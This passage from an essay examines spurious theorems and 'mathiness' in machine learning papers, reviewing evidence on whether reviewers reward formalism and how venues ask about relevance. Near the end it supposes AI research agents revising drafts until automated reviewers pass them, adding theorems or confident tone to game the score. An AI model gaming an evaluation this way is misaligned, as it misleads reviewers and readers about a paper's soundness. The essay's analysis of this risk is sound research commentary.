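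Yushun Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) that in practice people have a problem first and choose β₂ afterwards. They proved that for a given problem of a common type, Adam gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, provided β₂ is near enough to 1 and the other averaging constant isn't too large. The result also covers non-convex losses. Whether such a guarantee holds therefore depends on whether the problem or β₂ is chosen first, just as Lucas and Moll's result depends on the order of their two limits.

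### What the failure shows

People kept using Adam after its convergence proof was found to be wrong. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 with Adam in 2020, and PyTorch, a widely used software library, leaves AMSGrad, a variant designed to fix the problem, off by default. Evidently most people had chosen Adam because they had seen it train neural networks, not because of the proof. Even a correct proof would have been of little use to them, because it assumed convex losses and the losses of neural networks aren't convex.

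This supports Lipton and Steinhardt's suggestion that the theorem was unnecessary in an applied paper. It is much weaker evidence of why Kingma and Ba included it. They may have wanted to satisfy reviewers, or they may have thought a new optimizer should come with a guarantee because earlier ones had. Nobody knows whether the reviewers would have rejected the paper without the theorem.

Theory about convex problems was still useful here. The counterexample showed that Adam can give too little weight to rare, large gradients, and practitioners learned more from it than from the theorem. ICLR gave Reddi, Kale and Kumar a best paper award for this work, so a venue can also reward people for checking someone else's mathematics.

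Still, the counterexample was published three years after the paper, which was very widely read. Romer describes a similar oversight in economics. A proof in a 2009 paper by Lucas requires α/γ to be less than 1, but another formula on the same page implies α/γ = 1 + δ/γ, which is greater than 1 because δ and γ are positive. Anyone can make such a mistake, so Romer doesn't call it mathiness, but he takes it as a sign that colleagues, reviewers and editors were not paying attention to the mathematics. If they weren't, a proof may impress people who haven't read it, and its author gains little from making sure it is right.

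### Causes and remedies

Lipton and Steinhardt call their account of the causes speculative. They suspect that rapid progress has made authors complacent about weak arguments. They also blame the growth of the field, which leaves more papers for each reviewer and fewer experienced reviewers. Inexperienced reviewers may be more easily fooled by a spurious theorem, while overworked experienced ones may fall back on a checklist and favour formulaic papers over more creative ones.

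They also mention journalists and investors, but these groups probably have little influence on the use of theorems. A reporter is more likely to be interested in a program described as a "simulated brain" than in a convergence proof, and in Lipton's experience, press coverage sometimes attracts investors. Those incentives would encourage inflated language. Pressure to add mathematics would have to come mainly from reviewers, and experiments can measure whether they respond to equations.

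Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on their explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work. They think the answer can show whether a theorem is there to convey insight or to please reviewers. Kingma and Ba's theorem and the sepsis theorem would both fail this test. Kingma and Ba's is about convex losses, so they could hardly have relied on it to predict how Adam would train a neural network.

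Reviewers should ask whether they might have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. Suppose one paper presents a simple idea that improves performance and reports that two others failed. Another combines all three and reports the same improvement, without removing them one at a time to see which matters. The second paper looks like more work but contains less information. The same question applies to theorems. If a reviewer would have rejected the Adam paper without its theorem but accepted it with a faulty one, its authors would have benefited from including the faulty theorem.

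Lipton and Steinhardt concede that higher standards have drawbacks. Some readers of their drafts suggested that a fast, messy literature might make more progress than a slow, clean one. One example is a 2012 paper on image recognition that combined several techniques without testing them separately. Some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, but the experiments were so expensive and the results so significant that waiting might not have been worth it. Strict standards may also keep out original ideas, which tend to be speculative, and perhaps someone else could tidy those ideas up. Lipton and Steinhardt reply that following their advice often takes only a few more days, and that authors who can't follow it should publish the idea anyway.

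Testing three techniques separately takes time and computing power, which is a better reason to tolerate missing experiments than to tolerate spurious theorems. Leaving out an irrelevant theorem saves work for both the author and the reviewer.

### Rahimi's alchemy and LeCun's reply

A few months before Lipton and Steinhardt wrote their critique, machine learning researchers had argued about whether the field had too little theory. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS) for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had written ten years earlier. In his talk, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made real advances in metallurgy and glassmaking, he said, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi didn't mind people using methods that nobody understood to share photographs, but he objected to their use in health care.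 He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems to help explain why the methods work.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, answered in a post there that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have usually built things before anyone could explain them; the steam engine, for example, came before thermodynamics. He thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because it had already led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked. He wrote that preferring methods because one can prove theorems about them is like looking under a street light for keys lost elsewhere.

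If LeCun is right about that history, the taste for formalism did far more damage than a few spurious theorems could. Abandoning neural networks would be a sin of omission in Akerlof's sense. But LeCun had worked on neural networks throughout those years and was hardly neutral. Researchers also had another reason to prefer other methods, because neural networks needed more data and computing power than most of them had at the time.

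Rahimi's request is consistent with the complaint about mathiness. He wanted theorems that explain something about the methods people use, and spurious theorems don't. Researchers can put too many theorems in their papers and still understand their methods badly. The danger is that reviewers might respond to such a request by simply asking for a theorem. Most authors can supply one, but neither they nor the reviewers can be sure that it will explain anything.

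### Whether the habit persists

There is little evidence on whether these patterns continued into 2025 and 2026. In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) write that a growing literature finds machine learning papers claiming more than they have established, and they list mathiness among the faults. They cite other critiques and do not measure anything themselves. Their list also includes confusing explanation with speculation and failing to identify the source of improvements. It is so similar to Lipton and Steinhardt's that some of this literature may just be the 2018 paper and others that build on it. *pAI/MSc* suggests that researchers still recognize the complaint, but it does not show how often the complaint applies.

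Abdelmoneum and colleagues' own project, pAI/MSc, may matter more. It is a system of AI agents meant to turn a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper on machine learning theory with at most ten human interventions. They estimate that getting from a good idea to a solid manuscript with existing AI tools often takes on the order of a thousand prompts. In the planning stage, one agent argues for questions that practitioners care about, another for rigorous and possibly new mathematics, and a third for a compelling story. Abdelmoneum and colleagues say that such systems should enforce higher standards, although theirs can't certify that a result is correct or new.

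They also acknowledge that local correctness can often be checked, while no single automatic score can reliably measure the value of research. Systems like this could therefore learn to produce valid theorems long before they learn to choose useful ones. If anyone can generate a plausible theorem for a paper that doesn't need it, a hard proof will no longer signal effort or skill, and reviewers will have many more proofs to check.

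## Whether reviewers reward formalism: the evidence

Reviewers may never have cared much about proofs. An author who adds equations and gets a paper accepted can't know what would have happened without them, so a belief like the postdoc's can last for years whether or not it is true. Several researchers have tried to measure the effect. One added a meaningless equation to real abstracts and asked people to rate the research. Others counted equations or theorems in large numbers of papers and compared the counts with reviewers' verdicts, or with what readers did with the papers afterwards.

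### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012) moved from pure mathematics to social science and cultural studies, where he felt that people sometimes used mathematics to make a paper look more impressive. He then ran the experiment in *The nonsense math effect*, paying 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees 50 cents each to judge research from its abstract.

Each participant read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of them, containing an equation presented as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned anything the symbols could stand for. Half the participants saw the equation in the food-sharing abstract and half in the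 other, so any difference in quality between the abstracts would cancel out.

The abstract with the equation scored an average of 4.7 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was small, less than a quarter of the 21-point standard deviation, but it differed a lot between fields. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from Eriksson's reported averages and standard deviations.

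| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Eriksson had predicted that the equation would impress people from the humanities and social sciences but not people with technical degrees. The effect was at least as strong among participants who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

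Most machine learning reviewers have technical degrees, like the group that ignored the equation. This counts against the postdoc, though less than it might seem. With only 69 people in that group, Eriksson could easily have missed a gain of two or three points. His equation was also nonsense, which a technically trained reader can see at once. A spurious theorem can be valid mathematics, and only a reviewer who knows the subject well will see that it is irrelevant. A computer vision specialist may be no better placed to judge a staged strong Doeblin chain than a historian is to judge Eriksson's equation.

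A related experiment that Eriksson cites supports this. Non-experts found psychological explanations more satisfying when they contained irrelevant neuroscience, but neuroscientists rated those explanations no higher, and sometimes lower. Resisting this effect may therefore depend on knowing the particular material, and a general technical education may not be enough.

The added sentence is a flawed test of formalism because it also announces extra work. Some participants may have given the researchers credit for building a model at all, regardless of the symbols. Eriksson could have separated the two effects by also testing a sentence that announced an equally irrelevant survey. His participants also had about five minutes and nothing at stake, and 88% of them had a master's degree rather than a doctorate. But he randomly assigned where each participant saw the equation, so he can conclude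 that the added sentence caused the higher ratings. The larger studies of real papers can't establish causation for anything they measured.

### Theorems and acceptance

Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, used the 427 submissions to ICLR 2017, which made its reviews public even for rejected papers. They trained a program to predict acceptance from features such as title length, the number of recent references, and the numbers of theorems and equations. The best version correctly classified 65.3% of the test papers, compared with 57.6% for always predicting rejection.

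Kang and colleagues removed the features one at a time to see which mattered. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points without the information on whether a paper had an appendix, by 3.8 points without the number of theorems, and by 3.8 points without the number of equations.

These figures are weak support for the complaint because they rest on very few papers. Kang and colleagues describe a test set of 5% of the papers, or about 21. *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?* (Fytas, Rizos and Specia, 2021), which uses the same data, describes a test set of 10%, or about 43. In either case, 3.8 points amounts to one or two papers. Removing the average length of the text before a citation caused the same 3.8-point drop, though reviewers seem unlikely to look for that.

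Kang and colleagues repeated the exercise with 11,778 papers from the preprint server arXiv. Here the number of theorems was worth 1.0 point, or about six test papers, and the number of equations was not among the six most useful features. They had to guess which papers conferences had rejected, so they labelled a computer science paper "probably rejected" if its authors posted it within a month of a leading conference's deadline and it never appeared at any of the conferences on their list. Some of those authors presumably hadn't submitted their papers to any of these conferences.

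Another part of the same work has more bearing on what reviewers value. At ACL 2017, a leading conference on language processing, reviewers scored several aspects of each paper as well as giving an overall recommendation. In 275 reviews that authors and reviewers had agreed to share, the recommendation correlated as follows with the aspect scores:

- substance, 0.59
- clarity, 0.42
- impact, 0.16
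- originality, 0.08
- soundness, 0.01

Substance here means the amount of work, and reviewers are supposed to judge its quality under other headings. Impact is the closest item on the form to relevance because it covers whether the ideas will be useful to others. Squaring the correlations shows that about 35% of the variation in recommendations is associated with the substance score, and less than 3% with the impact score.

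This is consistent with reviewers relying on what they can see. Their impact scores also varied less than their substance scores, perhaps because people who are unsure tend to choose the middle of a scale. However, a reviewer who likes a paper may raise its substance score to match the recommendation, so the correlation does not show which judgement came first. The substance of a language-processing paper also usually comes from experiments, so the correlation is evidence that reviewers favour visible work in general. A preference for theorems would be one form of this.

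### Equation counts at ICLR

Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, collected 28,358 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. They compared the number of equations in a paper with reviewers' novelty scores for papers from 2022 and 2023, and with their contribution scores for papers from 2025. Despite the title, they did not test whether papers with more equations were more likely to be accepted.

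Across 6,387 papers, the number of equations had a correlation of −0.007 with technical novelty scores and 0.020 with empirical novelty scores, neither distinguishable from zero. Across 8,586 papers, its correlation with contribution scores was 0.054, which is tiny but, with so many papers, very unlikely to be due to chance. If someone picked two papers at random, the one with more equations would have the higher contribution score about 52% of the time, ignoring ties. The number of tables had a stronger correlation with contribution, at 0.093. Jung and colleagues suggest that mathematical formulation can serve as a signal of research contribution, but these results show that the signal is very weak.

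The equation counts were crude. A program extracted the equations from PDF files, and Jung and colleagues capped the count at ten per paper to limit the effect of extraction errors. A paper with eleven equations therefore counts the same as one with eighty, and most of the thirty-page sepsis proof would not change the count. Crude counts usually push a correlation towards zero, so the true correlation may be larger. Jung and colleagues also did not count theorems separately.

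Even so, if reviewers generally took equations as a sign of technical depth, going from no equations to ten should have affected technical novelty scores, but Jung and colleagues detected no effect. This is probably the best evidence that the postdoc's advice did not hold for ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Lipton heard the advice years earlier, and reviewers' tastes may have changed as experiments with large networks came to dominate the field.

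Extra material was more clearly associated with acceptance. Jung and colleagues report that 44.0% of papers with supplementary material, code or data were accepted, against 32.5% of those without. Like the appendices at ICLR 2017, this material can contain proofs, but also code and further experiments. A reward for extra work, or for having time to do it, fits the acceptance data better than a reward for mathematics in particular.

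### What readers do with the equations

If equations were a sign of better work, they should help the people who use a paper. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement the methods in 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 of them (63.5%), counting a success when he could confirm at least 75% of a paper's claims with his own code.

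Papers with more equations per page were less likely to be reproducible (p = 0.004), while the number of proofs had no clear relation with reproducibility (p = 0.13). Raff considered whether equations made papers harder to read or whether papers with many equations described more complicated algorithms. He found no significant link between equations and the difficulty of the algorithm, but the papers he could implement after a single reading averaged 2.25 equations per page, compared with 3.6 to 3.9 for the rest. He concluded that the most readable papers use equations sparingly.

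He also sorted the papers into empirical, theoretical and balanced ones, where a balanced paper combined mathematical reasoning with practical matters such as how to deploy the method. The balanced and empirical papers did better than expected and the theoretical ones did worse. So theory may hurt a paper mainly when it comes without the details someone needs to use the method.

Raff acknowledges that he made all 255 attempts himself. He wanted many of the papers for his own software library, and someone who reads mathematics more easily might have got different results. He tested 26 features, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.002. The difference between theoretical and other papers easily meets that threshold, but the result for equations does not. Raff also assigned the theoretical and other labels himself, and presumably knew by then which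 papers he had failed to reproduce.

Biologists have argued about a similar finding. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) counted the citations, excluding self-citations, that all 649 papers published in 1998 in three leading ecology and evolution journals had received by May 2011. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. The average paper had only 0.43 equations per page, even counting appendices, so one more per page is a large increase.

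The loss came from non-theoretical papers, which cited an article 35% less often for each additional equation per page in it. Theoretical papers did not cite articles with more equations less often, and they cited those of ten pages or more somewhat more often if they had over half an equation per page. An author whose referees are fellow theorists might therefore benefit from including equations that put off most other biologists.

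Fawcett and Higginson found no effect for equations in appendices and suggested that authors could move some of their mathematics there. Their data do not show that this would avoid the loss of citations. The 95% confidence interval for appendix equations runs from 35% fewer citations to 52% more, so it includes the 28% loss they found for equations in the main text.

Other researchers replied in the same journal. Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, blamed the readers and doubted that simple citation counts measure the value of scientific work. Fernandes (2012) pointed to Richard Feynman's popular book on quantum electrodynamics, which lets readers understand the subject without mathematics but leaves them unable to work in it. Gibbons (2012) agreed that theory should be more accessible, but saw very little evidence that authors can change how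 often they are cited by adding or removing equations.

Gibbons's objection to the advice is the strongest. Papers with many equations also contain more theory, and field biologists may have little use for theory in any form. Fawcett and Higginson showed that the pattern persists among the 247 papers with at least one equation, so it is not just a difference between papers with and without mathematics. But the papers with the most equations in that group are probably still the most theoretical.

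These papers had all passed review, which is another reason for caution. Suppose that, of 100 submissions, half have heavy mathematics, half are useful, and the two properties are unrelated, so that each of the four combinations has 25 papers. A journal that accepts every paper with at least one of the properties publishes 50 papers with heavy mathematics, of which 25 are useful, and 25 papers without it, all of them useful. Among published papers, those with heavy mathematics are now less likely to be useful, although the mathematics made no paper worse. The pattern that Fawcett and Higginson found could therefore come from journals that reward equations for their own sake or from readers who dislike equations, and their data don't show which.

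### Why correlations cannot settle it

Suppose someone found that papers with theorems were much more likely to be accepted. The theorems might impress reviewers, or they might make the papers better. People who can prove theorems might also write better papers in other respects, or theoretical papers might go to more generous reviewers.

Fytas and colleagues show how a paper's subject can mislead us about why it was accepted. They trained programs to predict verdicts on ICLR 2017 papers from the text of the reviews. Words such as "gans" (a type of image-generating network) and "convex" helped the predictions, though they mostly indicate the topic. The researchers point out that theoretical subjects might have a higher acceptance rate and also require more novelty. Novelty would then seem to win acceptance even if the subject was the cause.

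They tried to correct for this by using each paper's abstract as a stand-in for its subject, then looking for words in the reviews that still helped predict the verdict. The remaining words pointed to originality, clarity and substance as the main reasons for recommending acceptance. This method is useful for learning what reasons reviewers give, but less so for detecting a bias they don't notice, because a reviewer impressed by a spurious theorem will probably call the paper original or substantial.

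Reviewers at ICLR could be rewarding theorems to some extent even though the correlations between theorems and scores are near zero. An author with strong experiments may feel no need for a theorem, while one with weak experiments may add a theorem to compensate. Papers with theorems would then be weaker in other respects, and if they got the same scores as other papers, the theorems would have raised their scores.

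### The experiment that would settle it

A randomized experiment would avoid these problems by changing the mathematics and leaving the rest of the paper alone. Researchers would ask the authors of, say, a hundred applied papers to help produce four versions of each:

- the paper without a theorem
- the same paper with two extra pages of discussion in words
- the same paper with a two-page theorem that supports its main claim
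- the same paper with an equally difficult two-page theorem that is correct but spurious

Reviewers would each receive one version at random and score it as usual, without knowing what had changed.

If the version with the spurious theorem scored higher than the version with extra discussion, reviewers would be rewarding formalism itself. If only the version with the relevant theorem did, they would be rewarding something useful, and the complaint would be much weaker. Without the version with extra discussion, the experiment would have the same flaw as Eriksson's, because higher scores might only reflect a preference for longer papers.

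The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose scores on the six-point NeurIPS scale have a standard deviation of 1 and a spurious theorem adds 0.2 points, enough to change some borderline decisions. An experiment would need about 400 reviews of each version, or 1,600 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At NeurIPS in 2025, that would have meant one extra review from fewer than one in twelve reviewers.

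Conferences have run comparable experiments. The organizers of NIPS 2014 sent 10% of submissions to two separate sets of reviewers, who disagreed about more than a quarter of them, as Kang and colleagues mention. An experiment with deliberately altered papers raises more objections. Reviewers would have to agree in advance that some of the papers might be experimental, and no real decision should depend on an altered version. If reviewers suspected a trick, they might also read more carefully than usual, which would make a spurious theorem look less effective than it is.

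Even this experiment would test only half of the weak claim, which is that incentives influence authors at the margin. It would show how reviewers respond to theorems, but not whether authors include them to win over reviewers. To find that out, researchers could ask authors, before they submit a paper, which parts they would leave out if they knew it would be accepted.

### When proofs become cheap

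The studies of published papers so far mostly cover a period when a difficult proof took a person a lot of work, which is now changing. Abdelmoneum and colleagues note that AI systems have made progress on difficult mathematical problems, and ask how soon such systems might displace some of mathematicians' skills. As of February 2026, they thought the ideas and papers these systems produced still fell short of serious academic standards, but that may no longer be true of newer systems.

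The sepsis inequality in the earlier example signaled ability because proving it would take a strong theorist three months but a weaker one two years, and neither would spend two years on it. If an AI system made both twenty times faster, the strong theorist would need about five days and the weaker one about five weeks. Both would then write the paper, so the proof would no longer signal ability.

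Reviewers could respond by asking for harder proofs. If the system speeds everyone up by the same factor, a result that would once have taken the strong theorist five years and the weaker one forty will separate them again. Papers would become far more technical but no more relevant. But if the system does nearly all the work, both theorists might need a week for any theorem it can prove. Harder requirements would then separate those with access to better systems from everyone else.

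Losing hardness as a signal might even improve what gets published. In the earlier numerical example, the accepted papers averaged 0.51 above the mean in importance. If every submission is equally hard, reviewers can distinguish them only by how important they seem, and the average rises to 0.57. The improvement is small because reviewers still judge importance badly. The larger gain would come from authors, who would no longer have a reason to spend their last month on hardness.

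This assumes, as that example did, that difficulty is no evidence of importance, and also that reviewers notice the change. Until they do, authors who use AI to add theorems will have an advantage over those who don't, and a paper with no mathematics may start to look unfinished.

Jung and colleagues compared ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2023 with those from 2024 and 2025, when researchers could use ChatGPT to write fluent prose. In the earlier period, papers that standard formulas rate as harder to read were very slightly less likely to be accepted, with a correlation of −0.021. In the later period, they were more likely to be accepted, with a correlation of 0.102, although papers with shorter sentences also did better. Jung and colleagues suggest that language models raised the general standard of writing, so readable prose stopped being an advantage.

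That explains why the advantage would disappear, but not why it would reverse. Reviewers may have started to associate easy, fluent prose with machine writing. The mix of topics may also have changed, and the formulas count long technical words as difficult, so the comparison is only suggestive. If suspicion is part of the explanation, reviewers could come to distrust proofs too. Readers might then stop taking mathematical papers seriously, as Romer predicted, but for reasons unrelated to economists.

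Reviewing is also becoming partly automatic. Abdelmoneum and colleagues say that their system and an earlier one, the AI Scientist, rely on simulated review to judge drafts. In its stricter settings, their system can require a draft to reach a minimum score from its internal reviewers. The team warns that measures are easy to game once they become targets.

Automated review could recreate the incentive for formalism without any human vanity. If an automated reviewer scores papers with theorems higher, a system that revises a draft until it passes will tend to add theorems. The same would happen with any other feature that raises the score without making the paper sounder, such as a confident tone or a long list of references.

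Automated reviewers are much easier to test for this weakness than human ones. An AI reviewer can score all four versions of a paper in separate sessions without remembering the others, so 1,600 reviews might take an afternoon. Researchers could also put an error in one step of a proof, without changing the polished prose, and see whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the reviewer is responding to the appearance of rigour. However, the results would apply only to the model tested, which developers might replace before anyone published them.

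Software can also take over some of the checking. Once someone has written a proof in a formal language, a proof assistant can verify it line by line, and it doesn't become less careful as the proof gets longer. Proof assistants could have caught the error in Adam's convergence theorem before publication, but a reviewer would still have had to judge whether the theorem was relevant to training neural networks.

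## What venues ask for, and attempts to change it

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading general machine learning conferences, all ask reviewers about something close to relevance. But they mostly ask whether a paper matters to other researchers, and only sometimes whether it helps the people who have the problem it addresses. Reviewers may neglect the second question simply because they often aren't asked it. If so, a conference could easily fix this, since it can rewrite its review form every year.

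### Where relevance drops out of the forms

ICML comes closest to asking directly about relevance. It tells its 2026 reviewers to consider whether a paper addresses "an important or relevant problem" and whether even a modest, specialized improvement could be of practical use. Reviewers then score significance, which ICML defines as the paper's contribution to its research area. To earn a 5 out of 6 overall, a paper has to matter a great deal to one branch of AI or a fair amount to several. Being useful to a hospital doesn't meet that standard, so even a reviewer who was certain that the two-page note on refitting the sepsis model would save lives would still have to find something in it for machine learning researchers.

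ICLR tells reviewers that a paper should bring "new, relevant, impactful knowledge" to its community, and that failing to beat the best existing results is not by itself a reason for rejection. It also gives them two reviews from earlier conferences as models. In the favourable one, the reviewer asks which of two theorems are new, queries a step on page 18 and wants results on more test problems, but never asks who would use the method. In the unfavourable one, the reviewer complains that the paper never shows that its problem exists, but that problem is a technical flaw in a learning algorithm, so this reviewer is not asking about anyone outside the field either.

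NeurIPS does the most to separate kinds of work. In 2026, authors choose one of five contribution types, and reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret its criteria differently. For a "Use-Inspired" paper, NeurIPS asks reviewers to check that the use case comes from the existing needs of people outside the conference, rather than being invented to show off a method. Authors should compare their method with whatever those people use now, even if it involves no machine learning. For a "Theory" paper, correctness comes first and experiments are unnecessary. It can be significant for making progress on a problem the community already studies, and original for using a new proof technique.

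| | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks besides the overall score | Quality, clarity, significance, originality | Soundness, presentation, significance, originality | Soundness, presentation, contribution |
| Closest question to relevance | Are researchers or practitioners likely to use or build on it? | Is the problem important or relevant? | Does it bring enough value to the community? |
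| Must the method be new? | No, new insight can be enough | No, new insight can be enough | No such rule, but findings should be new |
| Types of paper in the main track | Five | One | One |

The marks for ICLR come from Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, which collects conference statistics.

The theorist with the sepsis bound would presumably choose "Theory", and reviewers could give the paper high marks without asking whether the bound helps the hospital. Whoever wrote the note on refitting would choose "Use-Inspired" and face questions about what the hospital needs. NeurIPS authors therefore face the hardest questions about relevance when they choose a category that calls for them.

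This is partly deliberate, because reviewers who expect experiments in every paper can push theorists into adding experiments that show nothing, which wastes as much effort as a spurious theorem. NeurIPS does apply a test of relevance to negative results, which may be purely mathematical. Reviewers should not count a negative result as significant if it concerns something that few people would need or want. Adding the same test to the guidelines for theory would do some good.

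Some venues use the word "relevance" more prominently. ICML's 2022 *Review Form* listed relevance before soundness and novelty among the things reviewers should comment on. For 2026, the first question about any submission to CoRL, a robot learning conference, is whether it is relevant. The conference's *instruction for reviewers* explains this as relevance to learning for physical robots, which is mainly a check that the paper suits the conference, but at least ties the work to machines that somebody might build.

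### What accepted papers justify

Conferences describe what they want in their forms, but they also accept papers that leave some of it out. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) surveyed 152 papers from ICML 2011. Of these, 148 reported experiments, and 34 of the 148 used only artificial data or standard data sets from a public archive at UC Irvine. Only one of the 148 interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from.

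Wagstaff, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives an example of what such an interpretation would add. Researchers had spent years competing to classify irises and mushrooms from the Irvine archive. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for a botanist sorting irises, but someone deciding which mushrooms to eat needs at least 99%. Averaging accuracy over both data sets hides this difference. She found no sign that this work had affected botany or the study of fungi.

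Wagstaff blames reviewers for part of this. To get into ICML or the main journals, authors had to show a "machine learning contribution", which reviewers often took to mean a new algorithm or a new theoretical analysis. Finding a problem worth solving, collecting the data and persuading people to use the result did not count as contributions. Wagstaff says she isn't setting theory against applications, because real problems can inspire theorists too. The papers she counted were experimental, so authors can lose touch with the original problem even when they aren't proving theorems.

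Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, looked at the reasons authors give for their work. They took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each. They then sorted the papers by how far the authors connected their project to a need in society:

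- 68% did not mention one
- 17% mentioned one without explaining the connection
- 11% explained it to some extent
- 4% explained it rigorously

They also annotated more than 3,500 sentences for the qualities that authors present as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of papers, generalization in 89%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Two annotators read 40% of the papers independently and agreed substantially on how well each one justified its connection to society.

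A paper can be relevant without addressing a need in society. One that makes neural networks train twice as fast helps everyone who trains them, even if it never mentions a patient or a farmer. The 68% figure therefore shows that authors could reach the top of the field without explaining why anyone outside it should care, but not that two thirds of these papers were irrelevant. Birhane and colleagues argue that authors write conference papers to win reviewers' approval, so the papers reveal what authors think reviewers want. If so, these authors thought reviewers wanted better numbers more than anything else.

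Even claims of better results were often poorly supported. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) examined 121 papers from the 2017 NIPS conference that proposed methods for learning to predict from labelled examples. Only 3% formally tested whether the difference between methods could be due to chance. While 55% compared the new method with the best existing one, 91% did not compare it with a guess that ignores the data. If one patient in twenty develops sepsis, a model that is wrong 5% of the time is no more accurate than a program that always predicts "no sepsis". A method that beats a good rival will usually beat guessing too, so the missing comparison may often be harmless. Still, researchers took more care to show that their methods beat other researchers' methods than to show that they were useful.

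Newer work covers more papers in less depth. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses software to find such values in abstracts from many parts of computer science. It leaves to future work whether papers that express certain values get more citations. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling and found that it favoured values that are easy to spot, so large automated counts may miss subtler ways that authors justify their work.

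### How novelty differs from difficulty

A reviewer can demand novelty, meaning that nobody has done the work before, or difficulty, meaning that few people could have done it. A reviewer with either standard would reject the note on refitting the sepsis model, because refitting is easy and statisticians have refitted models to new data for generations.

In other cases, a paper meets only one of the two demands. If the note had reported a two-line code trick that nobody had tried, it would have been novel but still easy. A sixty-page extension of a familiar proof to a slightly more general case is difficult but hardly novel.

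Authors respond differently to demands for novelty and demands for difficulty. An author whose method looks too easy can add a theorem. If the method looks too familiar, the author can add a component or give the method a new name, which hides the fact that the old method was enough. A demand for novelty also discourages replication, which a demand for difficulty need not do. If refitting a model also works at a second hospital, a third has much better reason to try it, but the second report is less novel than the first.

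Some researchers in theoretical computer science say that reviewers have penalised their work for being simple. In a comment on Scott Aaronson's 2008 blog post *Statement on conceptual contributions in theory*, Maleq Khan wrote that he and his colleagues had obtained good results with a simple algorithm, but reviewers kept complaining about its simplicity. He added that FOCS, one of the field's two leading general conferences, had published a much weaker result with a complicated algorithm and proof a few years earlier. Daniel Golovin said that some of his papers had narrowly missed acceptance with mildly favourable reviews. After he improved the results and simplified the proofs, the papers received far worse reviews at venues that were no more prestigious.

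Golovin's papers are close to a natural experiment, because the results improved while the work came to look easier. But different people reviewed the second versions, and reviewers disagree so often that a few unlucky papers are weak evidence. Authors are also more likely to remember and report such cases than cases where a simpler proof helped.

In the same discussion, Paul Beame wrote that when a paper attacks a known problem, program committees look mainly for a better outcome, such as a faster running time. They also give too little credit to an entirely new approach that only reproves a known result. He had seen authors and committees search for some tiny improvement that would justify accepting such a paper. These committees want a new result, even when the approach is new and possibly difficult. A simple proof of an old theorem doesn't meet that standard, even if it is the first proof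 that most people can follow.

### The theorists' statement

Aaronson's post contained the *Statement on Conceptual Contributions in Theory* (2008), dated 7 March, which he and nine other theoretical computer scientists had signed, including Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser, Richard Karp and Salil Vadhan. The signatories complained that program committees gave most weight to technical considerations and treated simplicity as a drawback. They used "conceptual contribution" to mean something that an author can explain briefly, with little notation, and that changes how people see a subject, such as a new problem, a new way of modelling an old one or a connection between two areas.

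The signers also explained why committees miss such contributions. Once people understand a good concept, it seems obvious, and they forget that it wasn't obvious before. The signers suggested asking anyone who dismisses a paper this way, "was it obvious to you before reading this article?" A long proof avoids this problem because it still looks long after the reader has understood it.

The program committee of STOC, the other leading general conference, had already added a sentence to its 2008 call for papers encouraging work that broadens the reach of theory or raises important problems for theorists to study. FOCS repeated the sentence in its own call that year. According to a report in the blog Computational Complexity (2008) on STOC's business meeting, the committee had agreed beforehand to be more open to conceptual papers that lacked technical depth, and it tried to treat simplicity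 as a virtue.

STOC accepted 80 of 325 submissions in 2008. The committee took five of 13 papers on congestion and game theory and none of 13 on metric embeddings, a technically demanding area that studies how to represent one set of distances inside another. These results are weak evidence that the committee had shifted towards concepts. At an acceptance rate of 25%, there is about a 2.5% chance that all the papers in a group of 13 would be rejected by luck, and somebody picked these two groups out of many because the results were striking. There are also no figures from earlier years for comparison.

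Three years later, in *On the status of intellectual values in TOC*, Goldreich (2011) examined how authors had motivated their papers in several volumes of STOC proceedings over three decades. He concluded that the field had come to attach less importance to intellectual values over roughly the last ten years. If he was right, one sentence in a call for papers had not reversed the trend. But he had signed the statement and says he felt this way before he began, so he could easily have read what he expected into the passages he interpreted.

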